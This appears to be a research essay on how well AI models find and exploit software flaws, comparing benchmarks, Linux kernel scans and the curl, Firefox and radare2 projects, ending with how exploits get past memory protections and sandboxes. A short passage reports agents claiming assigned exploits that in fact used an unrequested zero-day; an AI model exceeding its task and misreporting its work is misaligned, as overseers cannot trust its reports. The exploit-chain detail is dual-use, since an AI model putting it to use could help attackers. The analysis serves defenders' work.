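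The best of the ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62, and the weakest model found 38. Together, the ten models found 84 flaws in forty passes with summaries, four by each model. Each model found 12 to 20 more flaws in four passes than in one. Combining different models helped a little more than repeating passes with the same one. One pass by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, and twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, whereas four passes of GPT-5.6 Luna cost $128.

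The ten models also tended to miss the same flaws. In four passes with summaries, the average model missed 46% of the flaws, and all ten missed the same 11 and found the same 21. If the flaws were all equally hard and the models' failures were unrelated, the chance that all ten would miss a given flaw would be 0.46^10, or about 1 in 2,400, and together they would probably find nearly every flaw.

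Programming language explains much of this. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript and 63% of those in PHP, two languages common in web applications, but only 31% of those in C, which is used for operating system kernels and much of the internet's basic software. Nine of the 11 flaws that no model found were in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in JavaScript and PHP the evidence for a flaw is usually in the file itself, while in C it often depends on what many other parts of the program have already done. A skilled model therefore has a smaller advantage on web code, where cheap models already find most of these flaws, than on C.

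The 95 flaws are a biased sample because AISLE's own AI had found all of them. The test therefore leaves out any flaw too subtle for that system to find. The flaws were also public, and some models may have seen descriptions of them in training.

### The argument over Mythos Preview's discoveries

HoF-Bench grew out of a smaller replication that AISLE published in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples of what the best models could do, extracted the relevant code and showed it to much weaker models. Open-weight models that use only 3 to 5 billion parameters per token recovered much of the published analysis, and the ranking of the models changed from flaw to flaw. Finding such flaws might therefore not require an exceptional model.

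David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a harder test and got very different results. They chose six flaws linked to Mythos Preview in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and the video software FFmpeg. They gave each model the whole file containing the flaw, or both files for FreeBSD, without describing the flaw. The code ranged from 518 to 4,461 lines. Each model had three attempts per flaw, or 18 in all.

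GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, which cost $61 in total. A Claude model spent $88 and succeeded once, and Kimi K2 spent $3.50 without succeeding. No model found the old OpenBSD flaw. Four of the six successes were on FreeBSD, where the code copies attacker-supplied data without checking its length, a mistake visible in one place. Most of the other flaws required tracking a count or a condition across different parts of the program.

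The paper's results table lists "Claude Opus 4.7", but the model identifier in the methods section is dated May 2025, which points to the much older Claude Opus 4. The Kimi model was from July 2025. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best open-weight or Anthropic models could do in 2026. Each run also had a limit of 15 minutes and 20,000 output tokens per stage, far less than a serious search would use.

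Even so, the two tests together show how much it helps a model to be given the right piece of code. AISLE's small models had to explain why a short passage was dangerous, while the models in David and Gervais's test had to choose the passage themselves and often settled early on other suspicious-looking code in the file. This supports Salvatore Sanfilippo's point that a weak model can correctly describe a flaw it is shown and still be unable to find that flaw itself.

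Open search is harder still, because the searcher doesn't know which files contain flaws, or whether any do. A searcher with enough money can make up for not knowing where to look by examining every likely file. IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 扫描 Linux 内核发现 948 个可提权漏洞* that OpenAI's October run divided the most exposed 2.8 million lines of Linux into 5,034 pieces and had agents examine all of them. The pieces averaged about 560 lines, less than the median test in HoF-Bench, and this stage cost $316,500, or about $63 per piece. But the searcher still doesn't know whether a given piece contains a flaw. A model that raises false alarms does little harm in a test where every file contains a flaw, but over thousands of files the false alarms can outnumber the real flaws, and someone has to check them.

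Rediscovery is harder than open search in one respect, because only the assigned flaw counts. GPT-5.5 once found a different flaw on David and Gervais's list, and the attempt was scored as a failure even though that flaw would have been just as useful to an attacker.

### Open search in a web program

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran an open search on a real program whose flaws were not public. The program, which they call Conduit, is written in TypeScript and passes requests to AI models. Their harness used simple pattern matching to pick about 150 suspicious files. A model then examined each file and rechecked its own findings, and a separate review confirmed them and merged duplicates. The researchers tried 24 combinations of model and supporting software, twice each.

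The 48 runs found 265 distinct flaws. The best combination, built on the open-weight model GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60%) in its two runs. Thirty-eight of the flaws, about 14%, were each found by only one combination.

These figures can also be used to check the overlap method. GLM-5.3 found an average of 121 flaws per run and 160 different flaws across its two runs, so the runs had 82 in common. The overlap estimate for the whole program is then at most 121 × 121 / 82, or about 179. But the 24 combinations together found 265. The estimate is at least 32% too low because two runs of the same model miss many of the same flaws.

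Among competent models, the results on Conduit look fairly close to saturation. GLM-5.3 led, but Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model with only 27 billion parameters, found 96 flaws per run, and the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol found 95. Counting only flaws rated critical or high, the top five combinations found between 51 and 60.5 per run. Models assigned those ratings, which the program's maintainers thought were typically too high. Price had little to do with how many flaws a model found. GPT-5.6 Luna found 105.5 per run at 11 cents each, while Claude Opus 5 found 76.5 at $1.34 each. Only the weakest models fell far behind, with 21 flaws per run for Gemma 4 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

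More detailed instructions also narrowed the gap between models. When told only to look for security flaws, GLM-5.1, an older version of the winning model, found 30.5 per run and GPT-5.5 found 80. Adding guidance about kinds of flaws and common false alarms raised GLM-5.1's count to 71.5 and GPT-5.5's to 86.5. Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that a model's results could vary by a third between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

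These models levelled off at similar counts without finding every flaw. No combination found more than 60% of the known flaws in two runs, and later work on the same program confirmed 65 more security flaws and ordinary bugs that none of the 48 runs had reported. The models also missed partly different flaws, so an attacker using a different model from the defender would probably still have found some that the defender had missed.

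### Open search in the Windows kernel

The spread is much wider in Kim, Lee and colleagues' *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), which tested seven models on twelve Windows components, including those that read disks and handle network traffic. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program, as an outside attacker would. They had tools for reading machine code and a virtual Windows machine for testing, but no internet access and no hint about where the flaws were.

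Each model could write up to 3 million tokens per component. A report counted only if it included a program that crashed Windows again on a fresh machine and an explanation that matched the crash. GPT-6 Sol, one of the models tested, judged the explanations, and people corrected some of its judgments.

| Model | Flaws found | Could allow running code or gaining privileges | In three disk-reading components | In the other nine components | Cost |
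|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 24 | 99 | 17 | $4,318 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 18 | 39 | 17 | $9,788 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 5 | 19 | 6 | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 19 | 9 | 11 | 8 | $208 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15 | 2 | 9 | 6 | $2,478 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 13 | 5 | 7 | 6 | $5,020 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | $92 |

The counts add up to 248, but a flaw that two models found is counted twice. GPT-6 Sol found six to nine times as many flaws as each open-weight model. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 were tested in both studies. GLM-5.3 found more flaws than Claude Opus 5 on Conduit (121 per run versus 76.5) but far fewer in Windows (13 versus 56).

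The models differed more in which flaws they recognized than in which functions they opened. GLM-5.3 opened 113 of the 154 functions in which any model found a flaw, but reported flaws in only 13 of them. It ran about 12,600 experiments and caused 76 crashes, while GPT-6 Sol ran about 13,300 and caused 431. Kim and colleagues examined 110 findings that still worked on a version of Windows released nine months later. In 77 cases, another model had already opened the same function by the same point in its budget but never reported a flaw there.

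More tokens helped some models much more than others. Grok 4.7 found 18 flaws with its first million tokens per component, 6 with the next million and 1 with the last. Under the growth curve, each million tokens yields a fixed fraction of what the previous million did, so the first two counts are enough to estimate *a*. They give a total of 27 flaws and predict 2 in the last million, close to the 1 it found. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash slowed similarly, finding 10, 7 and 2.

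GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws in the same components, although Grok's results alone might have suggested that almost none were left. From GPT-6 Sol's first two results, 51 and 22, the curve would have predicted an eventual total of about 90, with 9 or 10 more flaws in the last stretch. It found 43 in that stretch. A slowdown suggests at most that a particular searcher is running out of flaws it can find, and even that conclusion can be premature. This counts against the idea that a ceiling for one generation of models is also a ceiling for the next.

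The size of GPT-6 Sol's lead depends on which flaws are counted. Three-quarters of the findings were in three components that read disk images, where its lead was very large. In the other nine components it found 17 flaws, as many as Claude Opus 5 and about two to three times as many as each open-weight model. Many of its other findings would only let an attacker read some memory or crash the machine. It found 24 flaws that might let an attacker run code or gain privileges, compared with 9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which cost about a twentieth as much. An attacker who needs only one such flaw could reasonably choose the cheaper model. GPT-6 Sol's advantage matters more to someone who wants many flaws or a flaw in a particular place, and to a defender who wants to find them all.

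Without the software that translates machine code into something more readable, GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer flaws at the same budget, but it still found 23. This partly addresses the concern raised by Bengio and colleagues that results from tests on source code may not apply to attackers who cannot see it.

### Repeated searches of Linux

Several teams searched the Linux kernel for flaws during 2026, which allows a different kind of comparison. In June the *Washington Post* reported that Mythos Preview had found 479 flaws in the kernel. Yan Shoshitaishvili, an associate professor at Arizona State University, used that number as a benchmark for work with his undergraduate students. He described the results in a keynote at the Black Hat security conference, according to a summary on WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET.

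His university team had found about 300 flaws with earlier GPT models. They attributed the difference to the workflow around Mythos Preview, so they built similar workflows around three GPT models, all older than Mythos Preview, and found about 600. They then trained the models on the properties of known flaws and found about 1,000, which was far more than the published figure for Mythos Preview and more than the team could keep up with reporting.

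This suggests that people can make up for a weaker model with a better harness and more training. How much they can make up is unclear, because the two teams may have used different budgets and different standards for what counts as a flaw, and the only account is second-hand. Training also makes the model more skilled, so the last increase is an example of more skill finding more flaws, not of a harness replacing skill.

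The number of flaws that the two lists share would be better evidence of how many flaws Linux contains than the length of either list. If 240 of Mythos Preview's 479 flaws were among the university team's 1,000, the overlap method would give a total of about 2,000. If only 48 were, it would give about 10,000.

OpenAI's searches of Linux are easier to compare with each other. In July 2026 it used GPT-5.6 Sol to find flaws and write exploits for them. That run found 166 distinct flaws that gave an ordinary user full control, at a cost of about $513,700. The October run found 948 such flaws for about $1.21 million. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies the newer model as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much and got 5.7 times as many exploitable flaws, so the cost of each fell from about $3,100 to about $1,280.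 These are the company's own figures, and they reflect skill at both finding and exploiting flaws. The workflow may also have changed along with the model.

The October run is also evidence that Linux still contained many flaws. The agents reported 2,308 candidates in the 2.8 million lines they examined and triggered 1,724 of them. The 948 that gave full control amount to about one for every 3,000 lines. Ozment and Schechter had counted at most one reported flaw of any kind for every 30,000 lines of code added or changed in each new version of OpenBSD. OpenBSD is more carefully written, and OpenAI chose the most exposed parts of Linux, so the tenfold difference only roughly indicates how many flaws the older searches had missed.

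In an earlier OpenAI run, according to Help Net Security, agents claimed 200 successful exploits for flaws they had been assigned. People who checked the exploits found that 20 of them instead used a different zero-day, which nobody had asked the agents to find. This is close to what the abundance argument predicts for an attacker who already has an account on an unpatched Linux machine, but it does not show the same for an attacker without an account.

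### New flaws

All these estimates describe code at one moment, but programmers keep changing it. Suppose they add *r* new flaws a year, and searchers find and fix flaws at a yearly rate of *b* per existing flaw. The number of flaws then settles at *r*/*b*, whatever it was at the start, so it reaches zero only if programmers stop adding flaws. With 50 new flaws a year and a *b* of 0.25, it settles at 200. If AI raises *b* to 1, the number falls to 50. If programmers who use AI also write twice as many flaws a year, it is 100 instead.

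Subtle flaws build up even if programmers rarely make them. If a program gains one very subtle flaw a year, and searchers find 1% of those present each year, the number will slowly rise to about 100. This may partly explain why, as Anthropic reports, many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. A model that can recognise flaws that decades of weaker searching missed may find many at once and far fewer afterwards.

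AI affects *r* as well as *b*, but it is uncertain whether it raises or lowers *r*. Schneier wrote in April 2026, without giving measurements, that AI-written software is generally full of flaws, partly because the models learned from insecure code and partly because many people who ask for it don't understand security. He also thought the models were improving and that tools for finding flaws would make it easier to train them to write secure code. If developers run the same tools before releasing a program, the flaws that remain will mostly be those the tools cannot find. That would lower *r* a great deal for obvious flaws but hardly at all for subtle ones.

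Much AI-written software will also differ from the programs in these tests. Schneier expects people to have AI write small programs for their own use, sometimes for a single task. An attacker usually can't get a copy of such a program to study, and a flaw in it exposes only its owner, rather than the hundreds of millions of people exposed by a flaw in Windows. The total number of flaws could therefore rise steeply without giving attackers many that they could use widely.

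Defenders can also remove flaws they haven't found by deleting code. In April 2026 the Linux developer Andrew Lunn proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for hardware from the 1980s and 1990s. Hardly anyone used the code, but AI tools kept finding flaws in it that volunteers had to fix. Tom's Hardware reports that Linux 7.3 drops other old drivers.

By November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had written that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which he said "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro. That would mean the backlog of reported flaws was shrinking. The number of undiscovered flaws could be falling too, or those flaws could remain until a better model finds them.

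## What later scans found in code already cleaned with AI

The arguments about a skill ceiling imply different results when a second AI system scans a program whose defenders have repaired everything the first one found. If the abundance argument is right, the second system should find about as many flaws as the first did. If the exhaustion argument is right, it should find very few, however good it is. If the counter-argument is right that cleaned code separates stronger attackers from weaker ones, a similar system should find little, but a better one should still find useful flaws.

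The open-source projects curl, Firefox and radare2 have gone through repeated AI searches for flaws since 2025, and their maintainers have written about the results. The severity of the flaws matters as much as their number, because an attacker gains nothing from a hundred flaws that appear only under a combination of settings nobody uses.

### curl

curl moves data across the internet, and an estimated 30 billion copies of it run in phones, cars, televisions and servers. The code is about 176,000 lines of C. Daniel Stenberg has led the project for almost thirty years, and he and five other maintainers decide whether a report describes a vulnerability and how severe it is. They now discuss low and medium flaws in public, and Stenberg, in daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites outsiders to dispute the verdicts.

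AI tools began searching curl heavily for flaws in 2025. That October, Stenberg (2025) wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that the team had worked through 809 possible problems reported by AISLE and ZeroPath, another AI tool for finding flaws. About 15% were real. He thought the maintainers had made most of the easy fixes and that returns were diminishing. By May 2026, these two tools and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably including a dozen or more for bugs that received CVEs.

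On May 6 Stenberg received the results of the first scan of curl with Mythos Preview. The results listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one and rated it low. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing. Epoch AI inferred that earlier AI tools seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could otherwise have found.

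The apparent exhaustion lasted only a few weeks. By late May, people were sending more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, and the maintainers had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for the next release, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits then spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. By June 12, the maintainers were treating one of these as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (2026). The June release fixed 18 flaws, a record according to daniel.haxx.se. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reported that four were medium severity and 14 were low.

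The oldest of the 18 flaws had been in the code since March 2001. It involved the reuse of connections, an area that the Mythos Preview scan had supposedly covered. The model missed it, and another system reported it within weeks. AISLE (2026) claims credit for it and for five others.

curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July because they needed a rest. On August 24, with three flaws waiting for the next release, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could not find any more and that Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, writes that AISLE then filed 29 reports and that within days the maintainers had accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all rated low. Fort works for AISLE and uses the result to advertise its product. He gives no costs, so AISLE may simply have searched harder. But AISLE had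 been searching curl for about a year, and the maintainers had fixed its earlier findings too, so the difference can't be explained by a new tool scanning the code for the first time.

On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the most important flaw, found with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software. When an upload failed in a certain way, curl kept using memory it had already released. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and make curl run the attacker's code. The maintainers rated its severity high, the first such rating since October 2023, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They did not rate it critical because an attack needs an upload of about the right size and depends on the memory layout, which varies between systems. Stenberg expects most attempts to cause only a crash.

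With every curl release, Stenberg publishes the number of repaired flaws on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026). The total since the project began was 176 after the January release (daniel.haxx.se) and 239 after the October release (daniel.haxx.se, *curl 8.23.0*).

| curl version | Release in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0 | January | 6 | none high |
| 8.19.0 | March | 4 | none high |
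| 8.20.0 | April 29 | 8 | none high |
| 8.21.0 | June 24 | 18 | 4 medium, 14 low |
| 8.22.0 | September 2 | 9 | none high |
| 8.23.0 | October 14 | 24 | 1 high, 23 lower |

These six releases fixed 69 flaws, compared with 170 in all the years before. The pace rose from about one flaw a week before the April release to four a week before the October one, so a year of AI searching had not come close to finding all of curl's flaws.

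Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the next batch came on November 5, when Anthropic's service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities, 44 of which it had rated low. The maintainers accepted five, all as low. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not even bugs, and one as simply wrong. Ordinary bugs thus made up about 80% of the reports, up from an average of 43% earlier in the year. Part of the increase came from the maintainers becoming stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. But Stenberg also describes AI models that try strange sequences of options until something unexpected happens, and he thinks the number of such combinations is almost infinite.

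Minor flaws in curl therefore seem practically unlimited, while high-severity flaws may be nearly exhausted. The many people and AI systems searching curl in 2026 had found only one high-severity flaw by October. That flaw was probably more useful to an attacker than the other 68 together, and an attacker who found it before Anthropic did could have used it. A better searcher still had an advantage, but it was limited to this one flaw, which was hard to exploit.

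How much this supports the counter-argument depends on when the flaw entered the code. The scan in May covered the same protocol, HTTP/2, and found no memory errors. If the flaw was already there, Anthropic's later search found something the May scan had missed. If a programmer introduced it over the summer, the earlier tools could not have found it.

Severity ratings can also understate the danger because maintainers usually rate each flaw by itself. According to Epoch AI, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noted that Mythos Preview could chain low-severity flaws into high-severity exploits. Some of curl's minor flaws could likewise be more useful to attackers in combination.

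### Firefox

The jump from one model to the next was much larger in Firefox. Mozilla first searched the browser with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a result, fixed 22 security bugs in version 148. Two versions later, in April, it fixed the 271 flaws its engineers had found with Mythos Preview. The engineers wrote that in 2025 a single such bug in a well-defended program would have been a red alert.

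The later search was probably more thorough than the earlier one, which weakens the evidence that code cleaned with one model can still hold many flaws for the next to find. Mozilla's engineers describe work that may require a team to put everything else aside, and the radare2 maintainer known as pancake estimates that the whole effort up to version 150 took more than 100 developers roughly two months. Opus 4.6 might have found many of the 271 with the same effort.

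Later versions of Firefox are a better test of Mozilla's belief that defenders can now find every flaw, because serious discoveries should become rare if it is right. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published on October 13, credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with finding at least six high-impact flaws. Five are in the parts of the browser that run JavaScript and WebAssembly, two kinds of program that any website can send to a visitor. Mozilla credits itself with finding at least nine more, including four that could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

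Mozilla did not say when defenders would find the last flaw, so six months of further discoveries do not refute its claim. Its own engineers and outsiders were still finding serious flaws in October, even though Mozilla kept searching with the most advanced models, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. The advisory names Burnett and her employer but no model, so we can't tell from it whether a better model made the difference.

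Searches of curl now turn up mostly low-severity flaws, while searches of Firefox still turn up many that Mozilla rates as high severity. Part of the reason may be that a browser must run programs written by strangers, which gives an attacker much more control over what happens in memory than a download tool like curl does. If so, the point at which extra skill stops helping will come later for browsers than for simpler programs, even if defenders search both equally hard.

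### radare2

radare2 is a free tool for taking apart compiled programs to see how they work. It has more than a million lines of code, and one person maintains it as a hobby. pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, describes years of testing with fuzzers and other automatic tools. Early in 2026 he also got access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, and fixed every bug it turned up.

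In October he asked Anthropic to include radare2 in its OSS Scanner. Two weeks later he received 372 reports, each with a way to reproduce the problem. He could test all of them and found no false alarms. With the help of several AI models, he fixed about 200 in four days. He then had the models look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code, and one report could lead to four more bugs. The list grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that only a broader redesign would solve.

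In this case, pancake concludes that Mythos found far more than OpenAI's Daybreak, but the model was only one of several things that changed between the two searches. He gives much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which builds the program with a memory-error detector, runs it, and checks each finding. He also thinks a prompt he wrote with GPT-6.1 helped the scanner reach obscure parts of the code. He doesn't say how long or how thoroughly he searched with Daybreak.

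The severity of the 372 flaws is also uncertain. In his subtitle, pancake calls them all critical, but the example he prints is rated high. The types he lists range from sandbox escapes down to denial of service, such as making the program use up all its memory, and he doesn't say how many there were of each.

Anthropic's scanner searched radare2 and curl within a few weeks of each other, so the results can be compared. It produced 372 reports for radare2, about one per 2,700 lines, and 45 for curl, about one per 3,900 lines. Of the curl reports, 41 described a real problem. The rate for radare2 was only about 1.4 times the rate for curl, although curl had been through many more AI searches. But curl's maintainers judged only five of its reports to be vulnerabilities, or one per 35,000 lines. Nobody has reviewed radare2's reports by curl's standards, so much of the apparent gap between the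 two projects may come from who judged the reports.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

The largest complication is that nobody has published how much was spent on finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the high and critical CVEs of 21 notable organisations in April and May, when Mythos Preview was spreading among Anthropic's partners. It found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, or about 3.6 times the baseline. If these organisations and others searching their software spent twice as much in May as in 2025, the cost of finding each serious flaw fell by almost half. If they spent ten times as much, it nearly tripled. The increase could therefore mean that flaws were becoming easier or harder to find.

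The results from the 21 organisations are also little evidence about cleaned code in particular, because some of them had probably never searched their software with AI on such a scale before. A first search of neglected code should find many flaws whichever argument is right. Even under the exhaustion argument, flaws run out only after defenders have found them.

Mozilla's CVE counts also changed because it now publishes a CVE for each memory-safety flaw that its own staff find, instead of one for all such flaws in a release. A release with 40 of these flaws and 10 reported by outsiders would have had 11 CVEs under the old rule and would have 50 under the new one. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that the number of CVEs is not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to publish one for every flaw they find themselves. Firefox has also had a faster release cycle since September,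 so each version now covers a shorter period of work than it did in the spring. The 271 flaws in version 150 are Mozilla's own count of what its engineers found with one model, so they aren't directly comparable to the number of CVEs in a later version.

New code makes it harder to tell whether a later search found something that the earlier one missed. Between the April and October releases, curl's developers made about 1,500 changes to the program, and any of them, including repairs, could have introduced a flaw. The flaw from 2001 shows that old mistakes remain, but the totals include both old and new flaws.

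Later searches also build on earlier ones. According to daniel.haxx.se, as soon as curl announces a set of flaws, some researchers give them to their AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repairs. A later searcher therefore starts with hints that the earlier one didn't have, which makes the later searcher's model look better than it is. Attackers can use the same hints, so repairing one flaw can temporarily make similar flaws easier to find.

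These complications don't rule out the counter-argument, but they limit what the three sequences show. The maintainers of curl, Firefox and radare2 fixed what one AI search had found, and later searches still found more. The sequences don't show that the later searches succeeded because of greater skill.

### What the next serious flaw costs

The cost of finding one more serious flaw is a better measure of hardening than the number of flaws found. That number rises whenever people search more, while the cost per flaw, for a given model and harness, rises only when the remaining flaws are harder to find. The cost is also closer to what an attacker with a limited budget cares about.

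Models can rank very differently by cost per flaw than by number of flaws found. In the Windows kernel test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol found the most flaws that might let an attacker run code or gain privileges, but each cost about $180 to find, compared with $23 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

No earlier search had cleaned the code in this test, but the results allow a rough estimate of the effect of cleaning. If Microsoft had first repaired everything DeepSeek found, DeepSeek would have none of its earlier discoveries left to find. Even if the 24 serious flaws GPT-6 Sol found included all nine of DeepSeek's, 15 would remain for GPT-6 Sol, at a cost of about $290 each. The stronger model's advantage would therefore grow, in line with the counter-argument. But DeepSeek's whole search cost $208, so a defender could have afforded to run it many more times, which might have removed some of the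 15.

OpenAI's cost per exploitable Linux flaw fell by more than half between its July and October searches, even though developers were repairing the kernel throughout. If the searches were otherwise similar, OpenAI's models and methods improved faster than the repairs made flaws harder to find. For curl, it would be very informative to know what Anthropic spent to find the one high-severity flaw, but Stenberg doesn't say.

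### A clean test

A controlled test would vary only the model and the repairs. Researchers would choose one version of a program and allow no new code apart from the repairs. A weaker and a stronger model would each search it for flaws with the same dollar budget, and reviewers would judge how severe each reported flaw was without knowing which model had found it. The researchers would then repair the flaws that a third system had found and have both models search the repaired version with the same budget.

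Let *c*(weak) and *c*(strong) be what each model spends per high-severity flaw. The important quantity is the gap between them, *c*(weak) / *c*(strong), before and after the repairs. Here is an invented example in which every search costs $100,000:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 20 flaws, $5,000 each | 40 flaws, $2,500 each | 2 |
| Repaired code, if flaws are abundant | 18 flaws, about $5,600 each | 36 flaws, about $2,800 each | 2 |
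| Repaired code, if cleaning separates attackers | 1 flaw, $100,000 | 10 flaws, $10,000 each | 10 |
| Repaired code, if flaws are exhausted | none | none | none to measure |

The stronger model finds fewer flaws after the repairs in all three cases, so a drop in its count would not settle the dispute. The counter-argument is right if the gap widens and the stronger model can still find flaws at a price attackers would pay.

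If the researchers repaired only the flaws that the weaker model had found, they would remove exactly the ones it can recognise. The gap between the two models would then widen even if they were equally good but missed different flaws. This could also have happened with curl in August, when AISLE's system found flaws after Mythos and Codex Security had found nothing more. Nobody has shown that AISLE's system would still do better if it had scanned first. Using a third system to clean the code reduces this problem, and the researchers could also repeat the test with each model as the cleaner.

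They would also need to run the cleaning system on the repaired code again. Galea Curmi and Wilde's results showed that two runs of the same model find partly different flaws, so the old model would have found some of the flaws that a new model finds in cleaned code if it had searched again. This control would separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more searching.

In a comparison between models, the choice of judges could affect the result more than the models do. Anthropic's scanner classified 45 of its findings in curl as vulnerabilities, and the maintainers agreed on five. If one model's developer graded its own reports while independent maintainers graded the other's, the first model could appear nine times as good with no difference in skill. The choice of harness also matters, because detailed instructions help some models much more than others. A test with a single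 harness might mostly measure which model that harness suits.

Future models tested on the frozen code may have learned about its flaws in training, because the repairs become public. They would then recall those flaws instead of finding them. The researchers could avoid this by counting only flaws that were still unknown when a model's training ended, or by using a program whose repairs stay private.

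Serious flaws in well-tested code are also rare, which makes the cost of finding them hard to measure. If a search finds one high-severity flaw on average, and discoveries are independent, it will still find none about 37% of the time. When a search costing $300,000 finds nothing, the researchers can say with 95% confidence only that such flaws cost more than about $100,000 each to find. A test on curl alone would probably find nothing with either model, so telling a stronger model from a weaker one would take many programs or a very large budget.

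Several published comparisons have parts of this design. Epoch AI thinks a private Anthropic benchmark may be the closest thing to an unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code. It is based on OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs fuzzers on open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered a crash in 61.5% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and the later Mythos 5 in 80%. The benchmark compares successive models on the same tasks, but a crash may be harmless, and the scores don't measure cost. Kim and colleagues gave several models the same code and token limit, but tested them only before any repairs. OpenAI's two Linux searches give a cost per exploitable flaw for successive models, but the searches had different budgets.

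A clean test would compare a weaker and a stronger model on the same program before and after repairs, and none of these scans did that. Companies that already search open-source code on a large scale could run this test most easily. Anthropic, for example, could run an older and a newer model on a saved copy of radare2 from before the October reports and on another with all 372 repairs, then publish how much it cost to find each serious flaw.

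## Turning a flaw into a working attack on protected software

A high severity rating is a judgement about what an attacker could do with a flaw, but the attacker still has to build a working exploit. Many attempts cause nothing worse than a crash, as Stenberg expects of the one high-severity flaw in curl. The point at which extra hacking skill stops helping therefore depends on exploiting flaws as well as finding them, and the two skills may level off at different points.

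### Why exploiting is a separate skill

An attacker can often find a flaw by reading the code and noticing that the program can do something its author did not intend. To exploit the flaw, she has to work out what the running program keeps in memory, which parts of it she can change, and which sequence of changes would make the machine run her code. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gradual build-up of powers. A flaw may at first let her overwrite only a few bytes. She uses that to read or write memory more freely, then uses the wider access to take control.

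There are reasons to expect skill at exploiting flaws to level off later than skill at finding them. OpenAI could divide its search of Linux among many agents because each agent only had to recognise flaws in its own piece. The steps of an exploit depend on one another, so a single agent must usually get all of them right. Defenders also keep adding mitigations, which make old kinds of flaw harder to use. However, Heelan's point that agents can quickly check their own exploits is a reason to doubt that exploiting will level off later.

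Skill at exploiting flaws also helps a model find them, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

### What each layer blocks

An attack that starts from a malicious web page meets several layers of defence before it controls the computer.

Memory protections are meant to stop an attacker who can corrupt memory from running her own code. Some shuffle the locations of code and data, and others stop the processor from running an attacker's data as if it were a program. A "stack canary" is a secret value next to the addresses that tell a program where to continue, and the program stops if that value has changed. Other protections limit where the program may jump.

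Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, adds its own sandbox. V8 keeps a web page's data in one enclosed region of memory and refers to anything outside it through a table instead of by direct address. An attacker who corrupts an object in that region controls only that region.

The browser also runs each page in a process with very few rights. Even if the attacker gets out of the engine's sandbox and runs her own code, that code cannot open the user's files or start other programs.

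The next layer is the operating system's kernel, which enforces the boundaries between programs. An attacker who takes over the kernel can remove the process sandbox and all the other boundaries. The kernel has its own memory protections, and the process sandbox limits how much of the kernel's code the attacker can reach. Phones layer their defences in much the same order. An attacker who sends a malicious message has to use it to take over the messaging app, then escape the app's sandbox, usually through the kernel or a more privileged program.

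### How chances multiply along a chain

If an attack must pass three layers and the attacker has an independent 50% chance of passing each, she gets through all three 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. With *n* layers and a chance *p* at each, her chance of passing them all is *p*^*n*.

More skill can keep raising an attacker's success rate for longer when software has several layers of protection. If an attacker gets past a single layer 90% of the time, improving to 99% adds only nine percentage points. If she has to get past three such layers, the same improvement on each raises her overall success rate from 73% to 97%, a gain of 24 points.

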